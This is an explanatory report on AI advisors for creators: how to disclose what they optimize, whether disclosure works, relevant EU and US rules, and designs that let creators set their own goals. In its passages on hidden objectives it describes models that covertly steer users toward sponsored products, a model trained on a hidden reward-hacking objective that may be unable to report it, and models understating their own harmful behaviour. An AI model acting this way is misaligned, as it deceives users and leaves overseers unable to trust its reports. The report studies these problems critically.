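People mostly ignore notices when nobody points them out. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, and compared labeled ads, unlabeled ads and no ads among 179 people. Of those shown labeled ads, 49% didn't notice any ads, and very few clicked the label for more information. In the early interviews for Smith and colleagues' study, people rarely used a panel beside the conversation that listed every tactic, and described it as overwhelming. They preferred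 the small tags, which they could read without opening anything.

The objection that nobody reads notices applies strongly to a settings page or a long policy, but less to a sentence attached to the suggestion. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot about its ads, which suggests that an advisor could also disclose what it is optimizing when users ask.

But companies have little reason to make a notice effective. Tang and colleagues found that people rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when the ads were labeled. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full card also made participants more willing to penalize the campaign behind the chatbot. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which users would accept ads in chatbots only with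 clear disclosure, but a company may not care about this if it believes users won't notice the ads. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be vague unless laws or competitors force companies to do better.

A creator can also try to counter a slant without waiting for the advisor to disclose it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short prompts that users could add when a chatbot's operator had told it to favor sponsored products. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. If an advisor suggests three titles, asking it to compare them all on the same points may be more useful than knowing who paid for the first. But the slant in these tests came from the operator's instructions, and the prompts may do less against one that came from training.

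### What human advisors do after disclosing

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest among doctors, auditors and financial advisors include disclosure. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave clients worse off. Clients discounted the advice too little, and advisors who had disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than they otherwise would have.

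Suppose a jar holds $20 in coins, and an advisor earns more if the client guesses high. An advisor who doesn't disclose this incentive suggests $24, and the client guesses $24. An advisor who has to disclose it suggests $30. The client, now suspicious, subtracts $3 and guesses $27, which is further from the truth.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisors expect clients to discount their advice, so they exaggerate to compensate. They also feel morally licensed to exaggerate once they have warned the client. The same researchers later studied both mechanisms directly in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

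Later work disagrees about how far this applies outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which feedback, penalties or professional norms reduce the harm. They doubt the encouraging results because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, report from a coin-jar experiment that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse when advisors have reputations to protect, and that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

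Cain and Banker's complaint applies quite well to the chatbot experiments, which make deliberate deception obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose, and Smith and colleagues' tags exposed an agent with a harmful goal. An advisor that sincerely offers good tips for raising watch time seems more like a doctor who believes in the operation they are paid to perform, and people may find such bias much harder to discount.

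An AI advisor might also exaggerate more after disclosing. Moral licensing seems a poor fit for a language model, but the strategic mechanism could still apply because it doesn't depend on having a conscience. If a developer trains an advisor on which suggestions creators accept, and creators become warier after reading a notice, training will favor whatever overcomes their wariness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled this out by design, because their chatbot was never told which notice a participant had seen. In Salvi and colleagues' labeled condition, the models mostly promoted books as before, but they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. That effect is small, and the models hadn't been trained to overcome the effect of a notice, so it is weak evidence of what such training would produce.

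### Vague aims and detailed recipes

A company could satisfy a weak disclosure rule by saying that its advisor "helps increase engagement". Engagement can mean likes, comments, shares, watch time or return visits, and advice that raises one can lower another. A deliberate mistake in a recipe video might attract hundreds of comments but make viewers stop watching. The disclosure should name the metric and the period over which the company measures it, such as average minutes watched in the first week.

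More detail brings a different risk. If a company published every feature its reward model favors, creators could game the system by adding those features without improving their work, and the model would become a worse guide for everyone. The features that once predicted a successful petition on Change.org lost much of their predictive value when an AI writer supplied them to anyone who asked.

The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep the reward model private, but a poor one for hiding the metric. YouTube already shows creators their watch time, so confirming that the advisor is trying to raise it would tell someone who wants to exploit the system almost nothing new. The advisor can also fairly safely disclose a trick's expected downside, since knowing that the trick makes recipes harder to follow doesn't help anyone perform it. Researchers don't seem to have tested how much disclosing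 an objective increases gaming, so companies that rely on this objection are mostly guessing.

A notice that mentions watch time next to every suggestion might lead some creators to care more about watch time. In Serra-Garcia's study, freelance writers changed how they wrote once they had a goal and a bonus, before seeing any data. Mentioning the downside as well would probably help, but this too is untested.

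### A model may not know its own objective

A creator can ask a language model advisor what it is optimizing and get a fluent answer, but there are good reasons not to rely on that answer.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are largely generic. A model's account of its own behavior predicted other models' behavior nearly as well as its own. Models also admitted to less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about an AI in general. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a harder case, in which researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, the hidden objective of exploiting reward models' biases. They then asked it 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training, and concluded that it may be unable to report the objective at all. A creator would want to ask similar questions of an advisor trained on clicks.

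Training can make models' reports about themselves more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that asked two models how heavily they weighed different features when making choices. The correlations between the reported and actual weights were 0.54 and 0.50, so the reports accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation. After training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75, or a little over half of the variation. The improvement carried over to subjects the training hadn't covered. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also trains models to report behavior they have learned, because their reports are unreliable without such training.

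*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests a possible way to check an advisor's account of what it is optimizing. In models that described their learned preferences accurately, the computation that produced the descriptions resembled the computation that produced the choices more closely than in models that described them inaccurately. If this result held outside the study's restricted setting, a developer could test whether an advisor's explanation was connected to its advice.

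For now, the developer is a better source than the model on what an advisor is optimizing. Jiang and colleagues could state AdLlama's objective exactly because they wrote the formula. But a formula describes what the developer rewarded, and the model may have learned something else, such as a tendency to use certain phrases that happened to score well. To find out, the developer has to test what the advice does. The problem is worse for an advisor like Ask Studio, which may have no formula to disclose.

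### A sample notice

Suppose a platform has trained an advisor on watch time, and it tells Ines, the cooking-video maker, to hold back her ingredient quantities until the end. The following notice could appear directly under the suggestion:

> **Suggested to increase watch time.** Viewers may find the recipe harder to follow. We don't measure whether they cook it. [Show a version with the ingredients first]

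If she wanted to know more, she could open a longer version:

> We trained this advisor by rewarding suggestions that increased minutes watched on cooking channels and by using creators' ratings of earlier suggestions. We earn more from ads when people watch longer, and you receive a share if you are in our partner program. We tested this change only for its effect on watch time and have no results on whether viewers understood or used the recipe.

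The short notice names a specific metric instead of the vague "engagement", and it reveals nothing useful to someone trying to game the system. The company writes the training details from its own records rather than relying on the model's account of itself, though those records can't show everything the model learned.

A short notice only partly solves the problem of unread notices. It is hard to miss the first time, but Ines may overlook it by the fiftieth suggestion. The platform could show the notice only for suggestions likely to conflict with a goal she has stated, which would make it rarer and more informative. But someone would have to decide which suggestions qualify, and the platform has an interest in deciding that few do.

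The link to another version is included because of research on human advisors. A client who learns about a conflict of interest but has no alternative tends to have only the biased advice to go on, and some studies that Smith and colleagues cite found that people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. With the link, Ines can compare the two openings and choose one without working out how much to discount the first.

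The line about what viewers lose when the advisor optimizes for watch time would be the hardest to get right. A platform that has never tested whether people can follow the recipe could honestly write for years that it doesn't know. Ines would at least learn that the advisor's confidence about watch time doesn't extend to cooking. To find out what her viewers actually lose, someone would have to ask them what they made for dinner.

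## What do laws and company rules require advisors to reveal?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a law that requires companies to tell creators which metric an advisor is built to raise. EU law comes closest, because it requires platforms to explain how they rank and recommend finished work. The EU and the US also forbid companies to mislead customers, but staying silent about an advisor's objective isn't always misleading. The strictest conflict-of-interest duties apply to people who advise on investments and don't cover software that advises on videos.

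### How platforms must explain their rankings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), usually called the platform-to-business regulation, protects businesses that reach consumers through someone else's website or app. Online marketplaces, app stores and social media services must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking, and explain why those matter more than others. Search engines must publish a similar explanation, since they often have no contract with the websites they list.

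A platform's explanation of its ranking must let a business understand whether, and how far, the ranking takes account of the characteristics of what it sells. Platforms have to base the explanation on actual data on how much each parameter matters, and they can't withhold the main parameters for commercial reasons. But they don't have to disclose their algorithms, or anything that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. EU lawmakers therefore decided in 2019 that platforms could name the main factors behind a ranking without helping people game it too much. Companies that keep an advisor's metric secret for fear of gaming would need to explain why advice is different from ranking.

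A suggestion about what video to make is not a ranking, because the video doesn't exist yet and has no position to explain. The regulation's introductory notes also exclude search engine optimization software, which helps websites appear higher in search results. That software was probably the closest thing to an AI advisor in 2019, so the regulation presumably doesn't cover an independent tool like Spotter Studio either. It also excludes advertising tools that don't aim to start direct transactions and involve no contract with consumers. This exclusion may apply to ad-writing tools like the one that ran AdLlama.

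The regulation could still apply to an advisor indirectly. If businesses can pay for a better ranking, the platform must explain how. Payment includes indirect forms, such as using premium features. A platform that ranked videos higher because their makers subscribed to its advice tool would therefore have to disclose this.

Many creators get no protection from the regulation because it covers only people who act in a commercial or professional capacity, are based in the EU and offer goods or services to consumers there. Ines would have a good claim if she sold cooking courses through her channel, but no claim if she posted recipes as a hobby. A channel that earns money only from advertising is a harder case, because the platform must be helping creators and consumers start direct transactions, although no money has to change hands.

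### A proposed repeal

The regulation is still in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The package would repeal the regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The law firm Kennedys notes in *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* that the Commission presents its repeals as consolidation, not a withdrawal of protections.

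The Commission's version would drop the ranking duty but keep a few provisions until the end of 2032, such as the duty to tell a business why it is being suspended. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, would instead amend the regulation and keep the ranking duty. It would delete several other articles, including the one that makes platforms describe what access they and their business users have to data.

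The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with Parliament can start once Parliament has settled its own position. The May draft suggests governments wanted to keep the ranking duty, but the outcome is still open.

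### Does a video idea count as a recommendation?

If the ranking duty disappeared, the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, would still give video makers some protection. Article 27, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. The duty applies to more than the largest platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2023), though small companies are exempt.

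According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Article 27 mainly protects consumers but also covers business users, while the ranking rules protect only businesses. Ines could therefore rely on Article 27 even as a hobbyist. Article 27 doesn't apply to search engines, according to the law firm Freshfields, so a food blogger who gets most readers from search would probably lose more from the repeal than a video maker would.

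It is less clear whether Article 27 covers advice. The act broadly defines a recommender system as one that a platform uses to suggest specific information to users or to decide how prominently to show it. YouTube's Inspiration tab shows creators existing videos on topics their audience has watched, which seems to fit the definition. A newly generated idea for a soup video is also information that YouTube suggests to a user, but lawmakers were probably thinking of feeds and search results.

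Even if Article 27 does cover the idea, the explanation might not include what Ines wants to know. Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters, and adds that platforms don't have to list every one. Parameters are a system's inputs, which are different from its objective, the result the developer wants. YouTube could truthfully explain that an idea came from her comments and her audience's recent viewing without revealing whether it had chosen the idea to increase watch time, clicks or her approval of the tool.

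Another article of the act bars platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. This would apply to an advisor that misstated its purpose, but it doesn't require a platform to disclose that purpose unprompted.

### What the AI Act makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, apart from some open ones, to keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must give this documentation to regulators who ask for it, but creators have no right to see it. The documentation describes the general model, so it may not mention instructions or training that a company adds when it turns the model into a title-writing tool.

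The act gives users much less. Developers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Under the act's original timetable, this rule applied from August 2, 2026. Ask Studio should easily comply, since YouTube introduces it as an "AI creative partner". Such a notice may have little effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling a chatbot as AI didn't make it less persuasive.

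Since February 2025, the act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Most creative advice would fall well short of that threshold. If an advisor persuades Ines to hide her ingredient list, her viewers may waste a few minutes, which would be hard to call significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to cover a chatbot that secretly pushed people toward ruinous investments.

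The Council of the European Union adopted amendments to the AI Act on June 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as simplifying compliance while keeping the law's main provisions.

### When silence misleads a customer

General consumer law covers advice tools as it does any other product. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies from misleading consumers through what they claim or leave out. It applies before, during and after a sale, and covers companies outside the EU that sell to people inside it.

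The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission's targets include dark patterns (designs that trick people into choices), marketing by social media influencers and personalization. As of mid-November, neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position.

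Both the directive and the proposal protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A hobbyist who subscribes to a title tool can rely on the directive, but a professional who buys the same tool for work generally can't. The platform-to-business regulation covers professionals but not hobbyists. A creator whose hobby starts to earn money may therefore lose one kind of protection and gain another while using the same tool.

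In the United States, the main general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The Commission enforces it and treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The Commission also acts against companies that deceive small businesses, so professional creators are less likely to be left unprotected.

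A company that promises its title tool "works only for your goals", but has trained it to favor subjects that suit the company's advertisers, would present a strong case of deception. The case is much weaker if the company promises only "better titles" without mentioning that it trained the tool on clicks, because many customers would expect a title tool to be about clicks. The law is better suited to checking claims about results. A company that advertises an increase in views needs a reasonable basis for the figure before publishing it.

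In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews that could mislead readers, because the tool could add specific details that the customer had never supplied. A settlement barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service, but the commission set the order aside in December 2025. The commission didn't ask in this case which metric Rytr had trained its tool to raise.

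### What an investment adviser owes a client

US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. They must find out what the client wants and must not put their own interests first. They must also disclose important conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. For example, if an adviser earns a commission on one of two suitable funds, the client has a right to know about the commission before choosing.

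A company that offers Ines an advice tool normally has no comparable duty to her. It must honor its contract and not deceive her, but it can design the tool partly for its own benefit and doesn't have to ask what she wants from her channel. The difference makes some sense, because bad investment advice can wipe out a client's savings and most bad titles do little damage. It is harder to defend when creators live on their channel's income and take most of their advice from the platform that pays them.

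In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment firms, proposed stricter rules for tools that optimize for, predict or guide investors' behavior. A firm would have had to check whether a tool put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. Disclosing the conflict alone would not have been enough. The commission argued that investors might not be able to use disclosures about complex systems that interact with them often and learn their preferences.

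Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet, and the commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The older fiduciary duty still applies when an adviser uses AI.

A similar rule for creative tools would be hard to apply. YouTube would have to show that advice to hold back the ingredient list didn't put its own advertising revenue ahead of Ines's goal, but YouTube doesn't measure that goal.

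### Rules that AI companies write for their models

Many advisors run on another company's general model, so that company's published rules may affect what the advisor reveals. These rules guide how the company trains its models and what it tells the public to expect, but they are not laws.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to pursue "hidden agendas" or lie about itself. A company that builds a product on Claude may keep its instructions confidential and limit what Claude will help with, but it may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. If a title tool's instructions tell Claude to favor titles that attract clicks, Claude can decline to reveal those instructions but shouldn't deny having any. A creator who asks directly might therefore learn that Claude has instructions, but not that they are about clicks.

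In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI prohibited them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counted concealing relevant facts as steering. OpenAI has since revised the document. The rule doesn't clearly cover steering users to increase watch time, because that aim would come from the company that built the advisor.

The two companies also made different promises about advertising in early 2026. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT and promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. It also said that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, a useful statement because it names a specific metric. But both companies' promises concern their own chatbots, so another firm could still build an advisor on one of their models and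 ask it for whatever keeps viewers watching.

### What platforms tell creators about their tools

YouTube warns creators that Ask Studio's answers may vary in quality and accuracy, do not reflect the company's views and should not be the basis for medical, legal or financial decisions. It gives a similar warning about the Inspiration tab and adds that the tab's ideas may be "inappropriate". For both tools, it reminds creators that they can reject suggestions.

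These warnings concern mistakes. They would not alert Ines to advice that is accurate about what will raise watch time but still wrong for her. Neither help page gives an objective for the tool as a whole.

On the Inspiration page, YouTube describes hooks as a way to encourage people to keep watching, and thumbnails as a way to help a video stand out. It also offers insights into how well an idea might "perform on YouTube", but doesn't specify whether that means clicks, watch time or something else.

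Creators may easily forget Ask Studio's warning because the same chat also handles support. They can use it to ask for a title, sort out an upload error, get a policy strike explained or check on a monetization appeal. A creator who has just received what looks like an official answer about a strike may then treat advice on what to film as more authoritative than YouTube claims it is.

YouTube says on its help page for the Inspiration tab that it does not use prompts and feedback to train the generative models behind the tool. The Ask Studio help page contains no such exclusion, so YouTube may train that tool's models partly on which answers creators like.

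Thumbnails generated in YouTube's Inspiration tab may carry a signed digital record of their origin. If a creator posts the image elsewhere, other platforms can read the record and could then tell how the image was made. But the creator still wouldn't know which metric, if any, YouTube had designed the thumbnail to improve.

TikTok's Creator Search Insights bases its suggestions on search demand. Creators can weigh that reason without knowing anything about a model, but they can't tell from it whether TikTok has other aims, such as keeping people from searching elsewhere.

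Meta has revealed the most about an advisor's objective, by publishing the formula for AdLlama's in a paper by Jiang and colleagues. But the paper appeared after the trial, so the advertisers who took part couldn't have read the formula while deciding which suggestions to accept. Few advertisers since then are likely to have looked for it in a machine-learning paper.

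## How can advice serve the creator's own goals?

An advertiser who had read AdLlama's formula would have known what it rewarded, but couldn't have changed it. When developers only disclose an advisor's objective, creators still have to correct each suggestion themselves. Developers could instead let creators choose the objective, or could change what the advisor shows them and how much of the work it does. Researchers have tested several such designs with writers and video makers, but have mostly measured whether people liked the result, and seldom whether it brought them closer to their own goals.

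### Setting the objective

Suppose Ines's advisor can predict both watch time and how many viewers will cook the dish. It has three possible openings for a soup video and ranks them by

score = average minutes watched + w × cooks per thousand viewers

The weight w is the number of minutes of watch time Ines would give up for one more cook per thousand. When w is 0, the advice depends only on watch time. The numbers in the table are invented.

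| Opening | Minutes watched | Cooks per thousand | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities held back until the end | 6 | 50 | **6** | 11 | 16 |
| Finished dish, then the full ingredient list | 5 | 72 | 5 | **12.2** | 19.4 |
| Ingredient list first | 4 | 80 | 4 | 12 | **20** |

The top suggestion is different at each weight. The advisor could ask Ines how many cooks per thousand a minute of watch time is worth to her, rather than asking for a decimal weight. If her answer is more than 22, she should hold back the quantities. If it is less than 8, she should start with the ingredient list, and if it is in between, with the finished dish.

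A slider running from "all watch time" to "all cooking" would look simpler, but it needs a common scale for minutes and cooks. The advisor could give the best option on each measure 100 points and the worst 0. With the slider in the middle, the finished-dish opening then wins with 62 points, and the other two get 50 each. If the advisor adds a poor fourth opening, with two minutes of watch time and 60 cooks, the watch-time scale stretches and the ingredient-list opening beats the finished dish by 75 points to 74, even though Ines would never choose the new opening. A fixed exchange rate between minutes and cooks avoids this problem.

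Ines could also set a minimum for one goal and let the advisor maximize the other. If she insists on at least 70 cooks per thousand, the advisor rules out the first opening and picks the finished dish for its watch time. If she needs income more urgently, she could require enough watch time to qualify for YouTube's partner program, then maximize cooking. A minimum is easier to state than a weight, but it treats 69 cooks as a failure and 70 as a success, though no real prediction would be precise enough to separate them.

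Either method lowers the metric. In this example, Ines gives up one or two minutes of watch time per viewer. Systems such as RELATE already combine several goals in one reward, which also lowers the metric, but the company chooses the weights. Researchers don't appear to have tested an advisor that lets working creators set the weights, so it isn't known how much of a metric they would give up or whether they would be satisfied afterwards.

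### Goals that are hard to measure or that change

Ines could give the advisor data on cooking by asking viewers a week later whether they made the soup. She would need about 1,000 replies for each version of the video to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80 cooks per thousand to 50, and about 17,000 for each to detect a fall from 80 to 72. People who cooked the soup would probably be more likely to reply.

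Ines could instead give the advisor a rule about the video itself, such as showing the full ingredient list within the first minute. The advisor can check this before anyone watches the video. The rule is still a proxy for her goal, but she chose it and can drop it if it stops helping.

Some goals are hard to express as a number or a rule. *Creator-friendly Algorithms* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 14 Korean YouTube creators and design workshops with 12. One interviewee sometimes wanted to convey a serious message or grow as an artist, and felt that YouTube's algorithm didn't respect that. A classical musician who also wrote songs wanted to tell the platform which of these identities a video belonged to. Another creator wanted YouTube to guarantee exposure for experimental videos.

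One workshop group wanted the platform to recognize effort as well as views, perhaps by detecting advanced editing. One member objected that this would favor creators with large budgets, and suggested counting how many videos a newcomer had uploaded instead. Both ideas would replace one proxy with another, and creators could raise the upload count by posting more videos.

The creators also asked for a way to test videos against the algorithm before uploading them, and for personal instructions on improving their performance. Both would tie them more closely to the metric. Creators often want an audience and an income, so an advisor that ignored the metric would serve many of them badly.

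The researchers turned the workshop ideas into a scenario about Liz, a fictional climber. When her channel reaches 10,000 subscribers, the platform prompts her to set a new goal, and she chooses to attract more men. It shows her that men in their twenties and thirties like soccer and e-sports videos and tend to leave after three minutes. Liz set the goal herself, but it is something the platform already counts, and the advice could lead her away from climbing. Nobody tested the scenario on real channels.

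People's goals can also change while they use a tool. After one of her videos passed 600,000 views, one interviewee could not stop thinking about the algorithm, and she said she would rather not have had its help. An advisor that learned goals from the suggestions people accept would treat such a change as a new preference and serve it. But if Ines accepts more suggestions about watch time, she may have reconsidered what she wants, or seeing the number every day may have worn her down. The advisor could keep her original goals on record and occasionally ask whether they still hold, preferably when she isn't looking at her figures.

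### An audience that answers questions

Several of the same researchers later built a tool that changes the information creators receive. *Proxona* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it turns the comments on a YouTube channel into invented viewers, or personas, that the creator can question.

Proxona uses GPT-4 to summarize the audience of each video and list the ways viewers differ. For a cooking channel, one difference might be skill, with "amateur cook" and "professional chef" as possible values. The system takes the 200 longest comments, plus a few from videos not yet represented, and infers each commenter's traits. It then groups similar comments and writes a persona for each group, with a name, a job and reasons for watching. The creator can chat with the personas, ask them to comment on part of a draft or build a new one from a different mix of traits.

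Eleven Korean creators, with between 1,100 and 56,200 subscribers, each planned two videos on assigned topics, the first with their usual tools and Google Docs and the second with Proxona. They rated their Proxona plans as more complete, at 86.8 out of 100 compared with 73.0, and felt more confident about their decisions. But they also spent the full 30 minutes on the Proxona plan and an average of only 14.6 minutes on the other. Some of the improvement might have come from the extra time, or from practice, since everyone used Proxona second.

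Some creators found viewers they had overlooked. One was surprised when a persona wanted to hear about lessons from her daily mistakes, which she had been editing out, and planned to include more such moments. Others deferred heavily to the personas. One creator tried to persuade them that an idea was worthwhile, then dropped it when they still disliked it. Two became exhausted trying to please as many personas as possible. The question about control got the lowest average rating of the questions about working with the AI, 5.18 out of 7.

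The study doesn't show that Proxona serves creators' own goals. The researchers assigned topics unrelated to the participants' channels and measured satisfaction with the plans. Participants didn't publish the videos as part of the test, so the effect on views is unknown. Some creators used the personas to pursue the metric anyway, for instance by asking what video would increase viewing time.

Proxona may not give creators a better understanding of their audience. Two evaluators checked 203 of the personas' answers and flagged 4.9% for referring wrongly to a video or its content, but this doesn't test whether real viewers share the personas' opinions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people who comment may differ from those who don't, and that language models may filter out critical views. For example, the viewers who best meet Ines's own standard of success may be the ones who left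 after forty seconds to buy ingredients, without commenting.

A creator who publishes recipes could use Proxona for her own goal by asking an amateur-cook persona which step of a recipe is confusing. The answer would give her a good reason to check the recipe, but it wouldn't be evidence that real beginners were confused.

### Asking first, then learning from edits

PersonaMail, an email assistant, starts with the writer instead of the audience. Yao, Yang and colleagues (*PersonaMail*, 2026) designed it after watching eight people use AI to write difficult messages, such as a request for a raise. The participants often knew the tone they wanted but struggled to describe it. One hoped a future system would help people consider every nuance from the start.

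Before PersonaMail drafts an email, the user describes the task and sees a panel of factors, such as how well they know the recipient, who has more power and which emotions to avoid causing. For each factor, they can pick a suggested answer or write their own. PersonaMail then divides its draft into parts and shows the strategy behind each. In a message canceling dinner, for example, the user could replace a vague excuse with a full explanation.

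When a user edits a sentence, PersonaMail prompts them for the reason and saves it with the edit so that it can offer the same correction later. Users can also save the settings for a type of recipient or situation.

Sixteen people first wrote an email with Google's Gemini chatbot and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail. They rated the first PersonaMail draft 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the Gemini draft. After revision, the ratings were 6.94 and 6.12. They also found PersonaMail less mentally demanding, but its questions took time. On first use, they spent an average of 10 minutes 21 seconds giving it instructions, compared with 6 minutes 2 seconds for Gemini. Revision was faster with PersonaMail, but the whole task still took about two and a half minutes longer.

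For the second and third PersonaMail emails, the average total time fell to 8 minutes 55 seconds, 42% less than with Gemini. This comparison favors PersonaMail because these emails resembled the first one and participants never wrote a second or third email with Gemini. Some of the time saved must have come from practice.

The ratings reflect the writers' own goals better than most of the evidence on these designs, because participants chose tasks that felt relevant to them and could judge whether the text said what they meant. But nobody asked recipients how they reacted, and an email that sounds the way its author intended can still damage the friendship it was meant to protect.

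Saved preferences may also discourage people from reconsidering what they want. One participant answered the questions carefully the first time, quickly checked the settings the second time and trusted the system more by the third. This is convenient for someone whose aims are stable. An advisor could similarly learn Ines's taste from her edits, but it couldn't learn from them whether anyone cooked the soup.

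### Two assistants instead of one

A creator may want to make something different from everyone else's work. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether suggestions from two assistants could help. Each of 247 people wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with no AI, one general assistant or two specialized assistants.

The single assistant was either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. People in the third group had both. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and voice and the other on structure and craft. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments while the other dealt with logic and evidence. The assistants gave short comments instead of writing the essays.

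| Support | Essay quality compared with no AI (five-point scale) | Similarity of ideas across writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.735 |
| One general assistant | +0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two specialized assistants | +0.23 | 0.737 |

Both kinds of help improved quality, with no statistically significant difference between them. Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, but using two assistants did not make them significantly more alike than using none. This suggests the pair preserved diversity, though the direct comparison between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Kumar and colleagues compared short summaries of each essay's main points, so essay length probably matters less here than in studies that compare whole texts.

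The experiment changed the number of assistants and their special roles at the same time, so it can't show which made the difference. GPT-5.2 also scored the essays and may have given higher scores to changes that it or a similar model had suggested, although its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample.

Working with two assistants made more people feel overwhelmed or confused than working with one, and participants found a single assistant more helpful. One participant described the suggestions popping up from both models as distracting, and felt less sure of their direction. The researchers chose the essay questions and measured quality, diversity and satisfaction, so the results don't show whether either arrangement helped people say what they wanted to say.

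Varying one model's personality is another way to vary the source. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) adapts Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, but draws its plot ideas at random from 300 written by ten AI personas. The study finds that this can reduce similarity among stories, but it compared only 97 stories in three groups. With groups that small, a standard test would miss an effect as large as Doshi and Hauser's about four times in ten, so finding no increase in similarity would be weak evidence that none exists.

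Two assistants trained to raise watch time might word their advice differently and still both tell Ines to hold back the quantities.

### Which part of the work should the person do?

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked where a person should step into a writing process that AI otherwise runs, rather than how AI should help a person write. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each stage. For others, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did every stage. For the rest, people filled one role and the AI filled the others.

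The study collected 427 story versions from 153 chains, and 227 people rated their creativity on a seven-point scale. All-AI stories averaged 5.10 and all-human stories 4.35. But the all-human stories were far more varied, with a diversity score of 0.53 compared with 0.19 for the all-AI stories. The score is one minus the average embedding similarity between stories written from the same prompt, and it was unrelated to story length in this study.

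Giving people a single role restored some of the variety, but how much depended on the role:

| Human role in an AI chain | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Drafts were about equally varied whether a person wrote the plan or the draft, but over two rounds of AI revision, stories with a human draft lost nearly twice as much diversity as those with a human plan. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI keeps most of a plan's story elements while changing the wording. People revising a story removed events or changed the purpose of events more often than the AI did. Human reviewers added almost no diversity, because the AI decided what to do with their comments.

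The researchers favor human planning, which they say kept creativity at the AI's level. This is plausible but not firmly established, because there were only about 24 chains of each kind and, after correction for multiple comparisons, the creativity of stories with a human plan did not differ significantly from that of all-AI or all-human stories. Revising gave the most variety but the lowest average creativity of the four roles (4.54, compared with 5.33 for reviewing), though the differences among the four were not significant.

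They then calculated which role was best for different priorities, using much the same arithmetic as Ines's weights:

U = u × diversity + (1 − u) × creativity

The researchers put creativity and diversity on a common scale and varied the weight given to each. Reviewing was best when diversity had a weight below about 0.20, planning between 0.20 and 0.50, and revising above 0.50. Writing the draft was never best. When the researchers added enjoyment as a third goal, writing became best only if enjoyment had nearly all the weight. These boundaries are uncertain because they depend on uncertain differences in creativity, but the calculation shows how one set of results can support different designs for people with different goals.

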